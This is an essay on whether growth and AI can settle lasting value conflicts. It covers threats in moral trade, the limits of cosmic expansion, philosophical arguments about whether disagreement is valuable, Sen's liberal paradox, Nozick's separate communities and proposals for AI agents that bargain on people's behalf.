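A fair trade leaves both parties better off by their own standards, but a threat does not. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob agrees, he has less left for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by Bob's standards than if Alice had never existed. Growth would not remove this danger, because a richer Alice could make larger threats.

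Threats could do enormous damage even if people seldom carried them out. Suppose 1% of all resources go into producing whatever somebody else considers worst, and the other 99% produce good things. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 minus 1, or 98, two points below the maximum. If the bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 minus 100, or -1, which is worse than if nothing had been produced.

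People who refuse on principle to threaten others would be at a disadvantage, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not cover every such threat, and Forethought suspects that no objective rule could. Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing these threats would be worth considerable sacrifice, but admit they have not studied the problem closely. Little has been published about it, partly because drawing attention to threats can make them more likely.

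Trade could also fail if only a few people hold power, since views that none of them share may get nothing. A majority can also prevent trade by outlawing what a minority values most, as most rich countries have done with psychedelic drugs. Even so, MacAskill considers partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one. He estimates that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is only about 5–10% of the best that people could feasibly achieve, though a world far short of the best could still be rich and peaceful.

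### When growth ends

Linear values provide the strongest argument that growth can only defer conflict. It runs as follows:

1. People can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, and can get only so much value from each unit.
2. So growth must eventually end.
3. People with linear values will still want more.
4. From then on, one of them can gain only at another's expense.
5. So the conflict between them will return.

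Fast growth would end long before the resources ran out. Tomasik puts humanity's power use in the 1970s at about 10 terawatts and the sun's output at 400 trillion terawatts, a difference of about 45 doublings. If energy use grew by 2% a year from the 1970s level, it would reach the sun's entire output in about 1,600 years. At 30% a year, it would take about 120. People would then have to spread to other stars. Because they could not travel faster than light, the volume within their reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is about 3% a year after a century of expansion and 0.3% after a thousand years. People might also learn to get more out of each unit of energy, but this would probably only delay the end of fast growth.

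The argument matters only if enough people hold rival linear values, and most people do not seem to want unlimited wealth for themselves. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in an absolutely ideal life. Respondents chose among lottery prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion (Quartz, *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*). In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, according to the University of Exeter. But someone content with $10 million for personal use might still want every galaxy to be full of people who share their religion.

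A few people with linear values could also come to own nearly everything. Forethought expects people with satiable values to sell distant and risky resources they do not need, and people with linear values would be the natural buyers. A few very rich factions might therefore end up in the final conflict, fighting over galaxies that nobody else wanted, although other people could still get hurt.

Most people alive today would probably consider the conflict settled if it would not return for a thousand years. The delay is less reassuring to people who care about the distant future as much as the present, as many people with linear values do. The conflict could also return much sooner, because whoever claims a resource first may be able to keep it. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse thinks AI and automated manufacturing could make expansion into space possible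 within decades.

The argument's last step is its weakest, because people can divide a fixed total without fighting over it. To a party with linear values, an even chance of getting everything is worth the same as half for certain, so the certain half is better if a fight would destroy anything. Tomasik cites James Fearon's more general point that two states with perfect information should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning over going to war. Such a settlement may be unfair to the weak, and parties who misjudge their strength may fight anyway. But an agreed share, like the drivers' 30% in the haulage firm, does not depend on growth.

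Tomasik thinks factions could most easily agree on shares before the first spacecraft leave. Each faction could take its own part of the universe, or they could send the same mixture of factions everywhere, so that none could take more than its share. Later negotiations would be extremely slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light years across, so sending a message from its edge to its centre and getting a reply would take 110 million years. Inspectors could do little at such distances, though factions living side by side in every galaxy could watch one another.

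Whether the settlement would last depends on who could enforce it. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. If rulers could not alter the AI, this would answer Acemoglu's objection that nobody can hold them to their promises. Moorhouse does not expect binding international treaties on space to hold. Tomasik also doubts that complex AI systems could keep the same goals for billions of years. If those goals changed, values in galaxies that had lost contact might diverge and eventually lead to conflict. The early settlement would then also have postponed the conflict, but for far longer than growth could.

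## Is disagreement valuable in itself?

The proposals for Drexler's bargains, moral trades and treaties over galaxies all assume that conflict is bad. Some writers object that a rich world without disagreement would have lost something valuable.

This complaint can mean three things. Disagreement might be *useful* in the way a smoke alarm is, which nobody would need in a house that could not burn. It might be *part of something valuable*, as an opponent is part of a tennis match and cannot be replaced by a ball machine. Or it might be *good in itself*, so that more of it would make the world better even if nothing else people care about changed.

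If disagreement is valuable only because it is useful, an AI that caught people's mistakes more reliably could replace it. If it is part of something larger, such as self-government, ending it would destroy that too, however rich everyone had become. If it is good in itself, people have a reason to create more of it. Conflict may not share whatever value disagreement has. For example, the two parties in the invented country could learn a lot from arguing about human teachers without learning anything from a riot outside a school.

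### Correcting mistakes

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case that disagreement is useful in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). If people silence an unpopular opinion that is true, they remain in error. If the opinion is false, people who never have to answer it forget why their own view is right, and eventually what it means. Mill thought that most often each side has part of the truth. For example, he believed that Rousseau, who attacked civilisation, was further from the truth than its eighteenth-century admirers, but had noticed how artificial and hypocritical polite society was.

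Mill thought that to learn the other side's case, people had to hear it from someone who believed it and would defend it in earnest, rather than from their own teachers. He contrasted the early Christians, who had to argue for their creed, with the Christians of his own day, who sincerely said that the poor are blessed but followed the customs of their class.

Still, Mill did not want disagreement to last for ever. He imagined an objector asking whether some people must persist in error so that others can grasp the truth, and answered, "I affirm no such thing." He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by their number and importance. He considered the loss of opponents a drawback, but a smaller one than the benefit of agreeing on the truth. Teachers could make up for part of the loss by questioning their pupils as Socrates did,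 or by playing devil's advocate. Mill also expected diversity of opinion to stop being an advantage once people had advanced far enough intellectually, though he thought that stage was at an "incalculable distance".

AI may have made opposing arguments easier to find, since a voter can now ask a chatbot for the best case against any opinion and get a good one in seconds. But a chatbot is a weaker substitute for people who disagree, because the voter has to want to hear the case and can close the window when it becomes uncomfortable, while a neighbour who believes the opposite is harder to avoid.

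Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought that calmer bystanders were the ones who learned. A polarised country has few bystanders, so its people could argue a great deal without learning much.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies similar reasoning to how companies build AI. The people who label training data often disagree, for example about whether a post is hateful, and developers usually keep the majority's answer. If seven people call a post harmless and three call it hateful, the dataset records only "harmless", even if only those three recognised a slur in it.

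Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on several lines of research to explain why this loss matters. People with different backgrounds know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they all make the same mistakes, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and one error in ten still gets through. A million copies of one AI adviser would have the same weakness. Members of a mistreated group who have worked out together how the mistreatment happens may also recognise it when others don't.

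Arguing also helps because each side looks for evidence for its own view and checks the other side's evidence more strictly than its own. According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, this is why groups whose members disagree do better at puzzles such as the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Disagreement is also itself evidence that a view may be wrong. A doctor who learns that a trusted colleague reads the same scan differently should become less certain of her own reading.

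These benefits depend on the task and the group. Different backgrounds help with complex or uncertain problems but may make little difference to routine work. Mixed groups also have more trouble communicating, and they gain little if their members are afraid to speak. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore value only disagreement that is relevant to the task, and they deliberately leave its political value aside. Almost all of their case is about how disagreement is useful. They also say that exposing hidden assumptions to scrutiny is valuable whatever the result, but this makes the scrutiny valuable in itself, and disagreement is only one way to provide it.

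### Part of freedom, character and politics

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that in some disagreements neither side is mistaken. As a value pluralist, he held that there are several ultimate values, which can conflict and have no common measure. Hampshire (1996), in *Justice Is Conflict*, mentions Berlin's essay on Machiavelli, who insisted that nobody can combine Christian innocence with political success. A monk and a prince may both live admirably, but no one can fully live both lives, and a higher income would not change that.

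In a 1958 lecture, Berlin argued that freedom of choice matters so much because people's ends collide, and that it would lose its central importance in a perfect state where they never did. He did not infer that disagreement is good. On this view, disagreement is to be expected wherever free people choose among goods they cannot combine. If everyone suddenly agreed about how to live, Berlin would have had reason to suspect that somebody had taken the choice away, and the loss to regret would be that freedom rather than the disagreement itself.

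Stuart Hampshire, an Oxford philosopher, saw a close connection between conflict and a good life. He rejected Plato's view that justice is harmony in a city and in a person's mind, arguing that neither will ever be harmonious and that conflict is not a sign of vice or defect in either. He thought people would always disagree about who deserves what, but that one rule of fairness, hearing the other side, holds everywhere. He also thought private reasoning comes from public argument, because children hear adults contradict one another and learn to carry on the same exchange silently. If so, people who grew up where nobody disagreed might never learn to weigh a decision. But this is little more than an interesting guess about child development, since Hampshire supports it mainly with everyday observation and with words such as "reviewing" and "judging", which describe what both committees and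 minds do.

Hampshire also thought that people define themselves by what they reject. Some monks lived plainly in protest against the splendour of the Church, and liberals reject any final authority over belief. Hampshire imagined telling a Catholic who had chalked "Remember 1689" on a Belfast wall to forget old injustices and build a peaceful future. He imagined the Catholic replying that a community that did so would cease to exist.

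A group may need something to disagree with in order to define itself, but the disagreement apparently doesn't have to be violent. In much of Europe, Catholics and Protestants stopped killing one another long ago, yet they have kept their separate identities and still disagree about the Pope.

Hampshire called the diversity of languages, cultures and loyalties "both unavoidable and desirable", which is as close as he came to finding disagreement good in itself. But he was a socialist who considered poverty beside great wealth an unnecessary evil, and he expected to go on fighting conservatives about it. Nothing in the lectures suggests that he would have been even a little sorry to win, as someone who valued that disagreement for its own sake would be.

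In *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?*, Ceva objects that his rule about hearing the other side lacks a justification that everyone could accept. A believer who is certain that God has settled a question may see no reason to listen to anyone else. Ceva proposes to base the rule on the parties' equal standing in the procedure, which all sides in a conflict of values could be thought to endorse, though the believer might not.

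The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes the strongest political case for preserving disagreement. Her view, a form of agonism, treats contest between opposed groups as a permanent and valuable part of political life. She distinguishes enemies, whom we want to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we accept. Adversaries in a democracy are all committed to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. Mouffe thinks that no argument can settle that disagreement permanently, and that every settlement leaves somebody out. She therefore rejects the hope she finds in Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that free and equal citizens could reason their way to agreement on basic principles.

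Mouffe thinks contest is part of what makes a country democratic, and that it is also useful. Where the main parties offer no real choice, she expects people either to lose interest in politics or to rally around religious, moral and ethnic identities, over which compromise is harder. This forecast about voters could be wrong even if she is right about democracy. She also doesn't think all conflict is good, since she distinguishes enemies from adversaries in order to turn the first into the second.

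Mouffe accepts that a democracy must exclude some positions, but says that any consensus about where to draw the line is a temporary product of power. That makes it hard to explain why a democracy's exclusions are better than a dictator's. She answers that people should take responsibility for the line instead of attributing it to reason, which is honest but doesn't help them decide where to draw it.

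In the invented country, Mouffe would object if an AI system chose the payout, designed the schools, and then told the parties that they had nothing left to reasonably disagree about. She would have no reason to object to AI making both parties rich.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Pluralism Against the Demand for Consensus*, recommends arrangements that nobody considers perfect but everyone "can live with". The wage earners might think a payout of a quarter too low and the shareholders might think it too high, while both prefer it to another year of strikes. They would accept the same arrangement without agreeing that it is right. Marsonet reports in *Pragmatism and Political Pluralism* that Rescher considered it dangerous and misleading to think that social harmony must rest on consensus. But Rescher did not welcome every quarrel, and he distinguishes productive from unproductive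 conflict in *Is Consensus Required for a Benign Social Order?* (1995).

Rescher (1985) argued in *The Strife of Systems* that philosophy's failure to reach consensus is not a defect. This does not show that disagreement is good, although people sometimes cite such remarks as if they did, because something that isn't a defect may still have no value.

### The case that AI could remove meaning

David Manheim and Ram Rachum make the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI in *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*, published on LessWrong in August 2025. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the right goals. By "conservative" they mean someone who respects existing rules and barriers until they are shown to do harm. They complain that most plans for AI come from people with the opposite instinct, and name Paretotopian plans like Drexler's as an example. In their view, looking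 for solutions in which everyone wins means assuming that the disagreement had no value of its own.

Without its examples, their argument is short:

1. Limits, friction and people with opposed commitments give life its meaning.
2. AI that satisfied every preference, or worked out a set of preferences that everyone would come to share, would remove all of these.
3. So it would remove meaning.

The support for the first premise comes largely from family life. A teenager whose parents say no to a late night may be hurt, but also learns that somebody cares enough to set a limit. An AI designed to prevent discomfort would never say no, and might offer the teenager virtual adventures that felt deeply meaningful and demanded nothing. Manheim and Rachum also argue that each exception to a rule becomes a precedent, so the rule only gets harder for parents to defend. For example, once most ten-year-olds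 have smartphones, a parent who refuses to buy one looks cruel.

The sequel, *Messy on Purpose*, which Manheim and Rachum posted that October, compares handing humanity's problems to AI with letting a chess program finish one's game. The program may save the position, but the person is no longer playing. They write that disease and death are worth defeating, provided that people still have something to do afterwards. They would give AI systems publicly agreed responsibilities and limits, and would avoid irreversible steps.

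They also appeal to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A simple case shows the difficulty. Three equally large groups rank human teachers (H), AI teachers (A) and a mixture (M):

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
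|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | H | M | A |
| Moderates | M | A | H |
| Enthusiasts | A | H | M |

Two of the three groups prefer school type H to M, two prefer M to A, and two prefer A to H. Whichever type the country chooses, two thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative. Manheim and Rachum conclude that people must either live with conflict or ignore the losers and eventually erase their culture.

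Arrow's theorem applies when everyone has to share one ranking. If each group can have its own schools, nobody needs to combine the rankings. Where a single decision is unavoidable, the theorem shows that conflict is harder to escape, but it doesn't show that conflict is valuable.

The first premise has a similar gap, because it groups disagreement with limits and friction, which can occur without it. A mountaineer climbing alone faces limits and friction but no disagreement. A nurse on a night shift may find the work meaningful because it is hard and somebody needs it. Even if a life without limits would be empty, it does not follow that a life without disagreement would be.

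Manheim and Rachum are more convincing about relationships between independent people. They say that parents do not succeed by producing copies of themselves, which seems right. A child who agreed with everything would hardly be a separate person, and a friend who did so would be more like a servant. Disagreement is essential to such relationships, so even a pleasant AI companion could not provide one if it always agreed with its user. Disagreement is therefore part of something valuable, though not every dispute between parent and child is worth having.

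The next post in the series, *12 Angry Agents*, treats conflict as useful rather than valuable in itself. It takes the jury in the film *12 Angry Men* as its model and proposes that conflict among several AI agents could produce a system with moral understanding or something like empathy. If that worked, conflict would be a good way to build such a system, but people who found a quicker way would have no reason to regret skipping the conflict.

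### What the critics said

One commenter on the first post suggested that strict rules are more valuable when resources are scarce. People fighting zombies need loyalty and discipline, because a guard who wanders off endangers everyone. When resources are plentiful, people can share and experiment with less risk. AI would probably make resources plentiful, so it should favour openness.

The authors replied that AI might well bring material plenty, but that people would have as much conflict as before because they want scarcity and conflict. As evidence, they pointed out that people now regard internet access and washing machines, once impossible luxuries, as bare necessities.

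That shows that people come to want more things, which is different from wanting to fight. A family that feels it needs a washing machine loses nothing when its neighbours get one too. The reply also weakens the argument it was meant to defend, because if people will always find something new to fight over, they need not fear that AI will take conflict out of their lives.

Another commenter defended *coherent extrapolated volition*, one of the proposals that Manheim and Rachum criticise. Under this proposal, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2004, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and had grown up closer together, and would act on those wishes where they agree. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky expected many disagreements to disappear under these conditions, but the proposal does not depend on that. If the wishes agreed only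 in part, the AI would act on that part, and if they agreed on nothing, it would report a failure and stop.

Manheim granted that the procedure could leave conflicts standing, but said that its supporters assume most of them will dissolve. How much this matters depends on whether the supporters are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that long reflection would bring people to one view. If it did not, the AI would have few shared wishes to act on, and people would still have plenty to argue about. The proposal threatens only the disagreements that people would give up anyway if they learned more and thought longer, and it is not obvious why they should want to keep those.

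The same commenter then asked about Manheim's claim, made during the exchange, that if agonism is correct, any solution aimed at resolving conflict efficiently destroys human values. Taken literally, this would mean that elections, markets and mediation destroy human values, because they all resolve conflicts more efficiently than war. Manheim answered that he did not think conflict was good in itself, but that he objected to solutions that "route around humans themselves solving the problems".

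The restatement is much easier to accept, and it places the value in people's own part in settling their affairs rather than in disagreement itself. Two neighbours who argue about a fence for a month lose nothing by finally agreeing, but they would have lost something if an AI had settled the matter overnight without asking them. On this version, AI may supply facts, suggest compromises and run the meeting, as long as people make the decision. A society that had reached agreement by its own efforts would fully satisfy the restated argument.

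Another critic doubted that any community could keep its rules once AI arrived, because groups that abandoned old restrictions would grow richer and crowd out the rest. Manheim largely agreed about the danger and thought the present course would preserve nobody's values. He said the series was meant to consider what future would be desirable before working out how to reach it. The AI researcher Joel Leibo commented on a draft of the first post. He and his colleagues have argued that societies can hold together without agreeing on values.

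### Two thought experiments

None of these writers clearly shows that disagreement is good in itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing such claims by imagining the thing apart from its causes and effects. For disagreement, that means comparing two worlds that differ only in whether people disagree.

Two imaginary islands have the same population, incomes and freedoms. On the first, everyone believes the number of grains of sand on the beach is odd. On the second, half the people believe it is even. Nobody ever counts the grains or finds out what the neighbours think. The disagreement on the second island does not seem to make it better.

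That example is trivial, so suppose the islanders disagree about whether animals have rights. The second island may now seem more attractive, but it is also harder to keep everything else equal. One reader may expect the islanders to argue and so be less likely to remain stuck in a mistake, which would make their disagreement useful. Another may like the variety of having both butchers and vegetarian festivals, but variety doesn't require disagreement. Violinists and drummers, for example, lead different musical lives without holding opposed views about music.

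The second experiment tests whether anyone would add disagreement where people already agree. Almost everyone today believes slavery is wrong. Suppose a pill could turn one person in ten into a sincere defender of slavery, with no power to practise it. Hardly anyone would want to hand it out. A teacher who worried that her pupils could not explain why slavery was wrong would follow Mill's suggestion and have one of them argue the other side for an hour.

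Perhaps slavery is too easy an example, because one side is so plainly mistaken. Suppose instead that the invented country has agreed, after years of free discussion, that people should teach children and machines should diagnose disease. Someone might still want to give a tenth of the population the opposite view, in case the agreement was wrong or some people had kept quiet out of fear. These reasons concern error and freedom. If we assume that the agreement is right and that everyone spoke freely, there seems to be no reason left to create the disagreement.

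Many religious people would refuse to end religious disagreement by pressing a button that converted everyone to their faith, even though they believe the faith is true. One reason is that the button would change people's minds without their consent. But some would also be sad to see the last synagogue or mosque close even if people had been freely persuaded over centuries.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest testing reactions like this by asking why the present amount of something is right. Someone who would neither increase nor reduce it, but can't explain why, may simply be attached to the way things are. Here the explanation is that people can love a particular community and want to keep it, as a family keeps a grandfather's watch that runs slow. That is a good reason to preserve the community, but it doesn't depend on the community disagreeing with anyone.

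Intuitions about islands and pills are not very reliable, so these cases can't prove that disagreement has no value in itself. But if it has any, people seem to give it almost no weight. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether seat belts save lives, and persuading one of them would prevent a death. No one would count the end of their disagreement as even a tiny loss.

### Who pays for a conflict

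Disagreement that benefits a society can still harm some of its members. A professor who enjoys debating abortion law can forget about it afterwards, while a pregnant woman may have to travel abroad for an abortion because of the debate's outcome. Mill observed that abuse does most harm to people with unpopular opinions. The majority can call dissenters wicked without consequences, but dissenters have to stay polite to get a hearing.

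Suppressing a conflict also harms people, and it can harm a minority more than an open dispute would. Hampshire remembered that in 1920s England, an employer could leave a domestic servant unemployed by refusing her a reference after a quarrel. Most people saw nothing unjust in this. He credited class conflict, stirred up by the labour movement, with new ideas about what was fair. Similar harm can arise from a dataset. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite models that were more likely to label posts in African American English as toxic, and they blame such failures partly on developers who discard minority opinions.

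The argument that pain gives life meaning also leaves open who should bear the pain. Rachum commented that social life has grown up around people's weaknesses, and that it would be difficult to have a friend with no insecurities. That may well be true, but the friend has to live with the pain of those insecurities.

In the original post, Manheim and Rachum mention a parent who sets aside three dollars whenever they override their infant's control of its own body, such as by taking something out of its mouth. They present this as an extreme case of treating every rule as an imposition. The practice is odd, but the parent pays for setting a limit, which most defenders of healthy friction do not.

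Growth could reduce some of these harms. A servant who lost her job after quarrelling with her employer would keep her home if she had a guaranteed income. Dissent is easier for people who can withstand the consequences, so a rich country with a reliable income floor might have more open disagreement than a poor one, but less misery resulting from it.

The same independence could make disagreement more dangerous. One critic on LessWrong argued that people with opposed values put up with one another largely because nobody can thrive alone. A shopkeeper who needs the money serves customers whose politics she hates. If AI supplied everything she needed, she could turn them away. Similarly, a faction that could feed and defend itself would have less reason to compromise. The critic concluded that AI systems should share human values closely, because the usual restraints on people who disagree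 would not restrain AI systems.

### Whether chosen contests would be enough

If a good life needs some struggle, people could choose their own. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use a club. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved most practical problems, Bostrom discusses a similar possibility that he calls artificial purpose. People would adopt goals, or accept them from others, to have something to strive for.

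Games can supply effort, skill, rivalry and a worthy opponent. They also avoid much of the problem of conflict burdening people who didn't choose it, because the players have agreed to take part. Hampshire counted duels and sports among the procedures that make a conflict fair. He observed that people have always felt a difference between the death of Pushkin, killed in a duel, and that of Christopher Marlowe, killed in a brawl.

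But a chess match involves no disagreement. Both players accept the rules, and each knows that the other wants to win. Playing chess will not correct anyone's mistaken belief about schools. It also could not replace politics as Mouffe understands it, because an election result binds even people who would rather not have taken part. Games are better at replacing limits and friction, which are most of what Manheim and Rachum fear losing.

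A player can also quit a game, whereas a curfew matters to a teenager partly because the teenager can't cancel it. Adults sometimes solve this problem by binding themselves, as when monks take vows, soldiers enlist for years, and couples marry in front of family and friends. A rich society could allow communities with strict rules and penalties for leaving, and people who thought life had become too soft could join one. Their children would not have chosen to join, so someone would have to decide how easily they could leave.

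Some limits work only if other people observe them too. A mother who wants her son to grow up without a smartphone can refuse to buy him one. But she probably remembers a street full of bored children looking for something to do when she was young, and she cannot give him that while every other family on the street has phones. If enough parents feel as she does, wealth could help them move to the same town. If she wants the whole country to give up phones, she is making a demand on everyone else, and other parents can fairly answer that she may raise her son without a phone, but their children did not ask to give up theirs.

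## Ways of living with disagreement that lasts

A mother who wants every family in the country to give up smartphones cannot buy what she wants, because it depends on other people living differently. Many of the conflicts that growth leaves unresolved are like this. Some believers, for example, cannot accept casinos anywhere in their country. If people cared only about their own lives, a rich country could provide temples for believers and casinos for gamblers, and neither group would have to think about the other.

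### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that concern about how others live can make personal freedom conflict with what everyone involved wants. His example has two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

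| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude thinks the book is filthy and would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

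Suppose each person may decide what they read. Lewd then decides between reading the book and nobody reading it, and chooses to read it. Prude decides between reading it and nobody reading it, and chooses not to. Respecting their freedom therefore leads to Lewd reading the book, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it. Sen proved that if a rule for making social choices gives at least two people the final say over one personal matter each, it cannot always avoid outcomes that everyone considers worse than an available alternative.

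Making Lewd and Prude a thousand times richer would not remove their conflict. Each could buy a copy of the book, so copies would no longer be scarce. Left to choose for themselves, Lewd would read it and Prude would not, yet both would still prefer that Prude read it and Lewd did not. The proof depends only on how people rank the outcomes, and extra income they receive regardless of who reads the book does not change those rankings.

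They could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. Some philosophers think this removes the paradox, because people who trade away a right are still exercising it. But once they are home, Prude has every reason to leave the book unopened and Lewd has every reason to find another copy. Somebody would have to watch them both, which is a strange way to protect their freedom. (Either way, they could have signed it when they were poor.)

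Asking who cares more doesn't resolve the paradox either. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) explained that comparing people's gains and losses can get around Arrow's theorem but not the liberal paradox. Lewd has a claim to choose what Lewd reads because it is Lewd's own reading, and that claim would be just as strong if Prude cared twice as much. The paradox also doesn't depend on everyone describing the choice in the same way. The science website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a version in which each person may understand the same events differently.

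Sen's own solution is to treat neither personal freedom nor unanimous preference as absolute, and to ask which one people think should take priority. Prude may hate the thought of Lewd reading the book and still believe that this feeling should not count. A country where most people think this way can live with a great deal of disagreement at any level of income.

### When the neighbours keep pigs, or digital minds

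Prude has no business controlling what Lewd reads, so it is easy to say that Prude should learn to live with Lewd's choices. That is much harder to say when a third party might be suffering.

Suppose a company offers to run ten thousand digital minds as household servants in one of two distant communities. Nobody knows whether these minds feel anything. The Easterners think the arrangement is slavery and want nobody to have the servants, but they would rather take them in and treat them kindly than leave them to the Westerners. The Westerners want the servants, but would prefer that the Easterners take them and get over their prejudice. The two communities' rankings match those of Prude and Lewd. If each community decides for itself, the servants go to the Westerners, although both communities would rather they went to the Easterners.

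But if the minds can suffer, keeping them is not the Westerners' private affair. The Westerners see it as a personal choice, like choosing a book, while the Easterners see it as more like assault. They cannot settle this by agreeing to leave each other's private choices alone, because they disagree about whether this is one. A vegetarian town has the same quarrel with a town that keeps pigs in crates, even if the vegetarians never see or smell the pigs.

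Wealth can help when people value only what a disputed practice produces. Westerners who just want clean houses could use machines that certainly feel nothing, and the pig farmers' customers might be happy with meat grown from cells. Rich objectors can also pay people to give up the practice. In 1833 the British parliament voted 20 million pounds, about 40% of the state's yearly budget, to compensate slave owners in its colonies. The people they had enslaved got none of it, but the money helped to end slavery there, which the owners kept up for profit. It would probably have achieved less if the owners had thought slavery was a sacred duty.

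Growth can also make the grievance larger. If the Westerners become a thousand times richer and spend the same share of their income on servants, they could run a thousand times as many minds. By the Easterners' standards, the wrong would then be many times greater, and the Easterners' own higher income would not compensate for it.

### Separate communities and the right to leave

One old answer is for people who disagree to live apart. The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any single way of life could be best for everyone, so he proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members had joined freely and could leave.

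Letting communities set their own rules works mainly because people have the right to leave. If a community takes more from its members than it gives them, they move somewhere better, and the community must reform or shrink. In the invented country, one town could reserve teaching for people while another used AI, and parents could move between them. Communities would also learn from one another's failures, which is difficult under a single national policy.

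How well the right to leave a community protects people depends on how hard it is to leave. If leaving costs a member $20,000, that person may stay even if the community treats them up to $20,000 worse than their best alternative would. Growth should help, because a rich country can pay for people to move and provide them with an income wherever they live. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court heard a claim from Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds all property in common. Their colony had expelled them for joining another church, and they wanted a share of its assets. The court rejected their claim because they had agreed to own nothing individually. A guaranteed income would have made their position much less desperate, but it could not have replaced the families and friends they left behind.

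Someone also has to make sure that communities let people leave. Nozick accepted that this required a central authority, which would also stop communities from invading one another and judge their disputes. He saw hard cases, such as a doctor who wants to leave a community that paid for her training in return for a promise to work there. No community can opt out of the authority, since one that could refuse its rulings could stop its members from leaving. The authority therefore has to be stronger than every community without ruling them. A large difference in AI capabilities would make this harder, because a community with much better AI than the authority could keep its members from leaving whatever the law required.

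Children do not choose the community they are born into, and they cannot leave it on their own. Nozick thought they had to learn what other lives were available, but he noted that a strict community might consider it essential that they never find out. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about fourteen, two years earlier than the state required. Justice Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, since a child kept out of high school might never be able to become a pianist or an astronaut. However rich a society becomes, it still has to choose between requiring more schooling, which will mean fewer children stay Amish, and requiring less, which will make the right to leave mean little to those who might have wanted to go.

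The servants in the Westerners' houses are worse off than the children. A digital mind runs on a computer that somebody else owns, and it cannot leave unless the owner copies it to another machine. The two communities disagree about whether it has a right to leave.

Nozick distinguished between people who want to force everyone into their ideal society, people who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and people who only want it to exist somewhere for those who choose it. His framework gives the last group all it wants, and the persuaders can live with it, but it forbids the use of force. It therefore settles conflicts over how others live by ruling against the people who would impose their ideal. That may be the right decision, but they will still feel that their claim is unmet.

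### AI agents that bargain for each person

People who share a street, a river or a sky cannot separate so easily. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that AI should help them make deals instead. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Coase's argument about efficient bargains holds only where bargaining is easy. It is usually hard because of *transaction costs*, the effort of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result, so governments impose one rule on everybody. Krier expects AI agents, each representing one person and familiar with that person's wishes, to eliminate most of these costs.

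Krier gives the example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today the two sides fight for influence over the planning authority. Under Krier's proposal, each homeowner would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the answers into a single offer for the developer to take or leave. Suppose nine of ten owners would accept $50,000 each, and the tenth, who loves the view, would accept $140,000. Everyone receives the same price, so the developer would have to pay each owner $140,000, or $1.4 million in total. If the site is worth $2 million to the developer, the building goes up and each owner gets at least what they asked for. If it is worth only $1 million, the neighbourhood stays as it is.

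With these numbers, an owner can sometimes gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues that owners have no reason to, because an inflated figure could kill the deal and would not increase the owner's own payment. If the tenth owner asks for $190,000, the total comes to $1.9 million, the developer still pays, and everyone gets $50,000 more. Any of the other nine could try the same thing. If one of them guesses wrong and asks for $210,000, a worthwhile deal collapses. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even one buyer and one seller who hide what a thing is worth to them cannot in general be sure of making every worthwhile deal without outside money, a problem that faster negotiation doesn't remove.

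Krier also proposes rules for people who name absurd prices. They could lose voting weight, or pay a regular tax on the price they name. At a rate of 1%, an owner who demanded $10 million to allow the building would owe $100,000 a year. A group that blocked a project would also have to compensate the people who lost out, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. These rules might work well against bluffers, but they would be hard on people who truthfully say that no sum would be enough. A congregation that would never sell its churchyard would have to name a price anyway and pay tax on it every year.

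### Whether the rich would win every bargain

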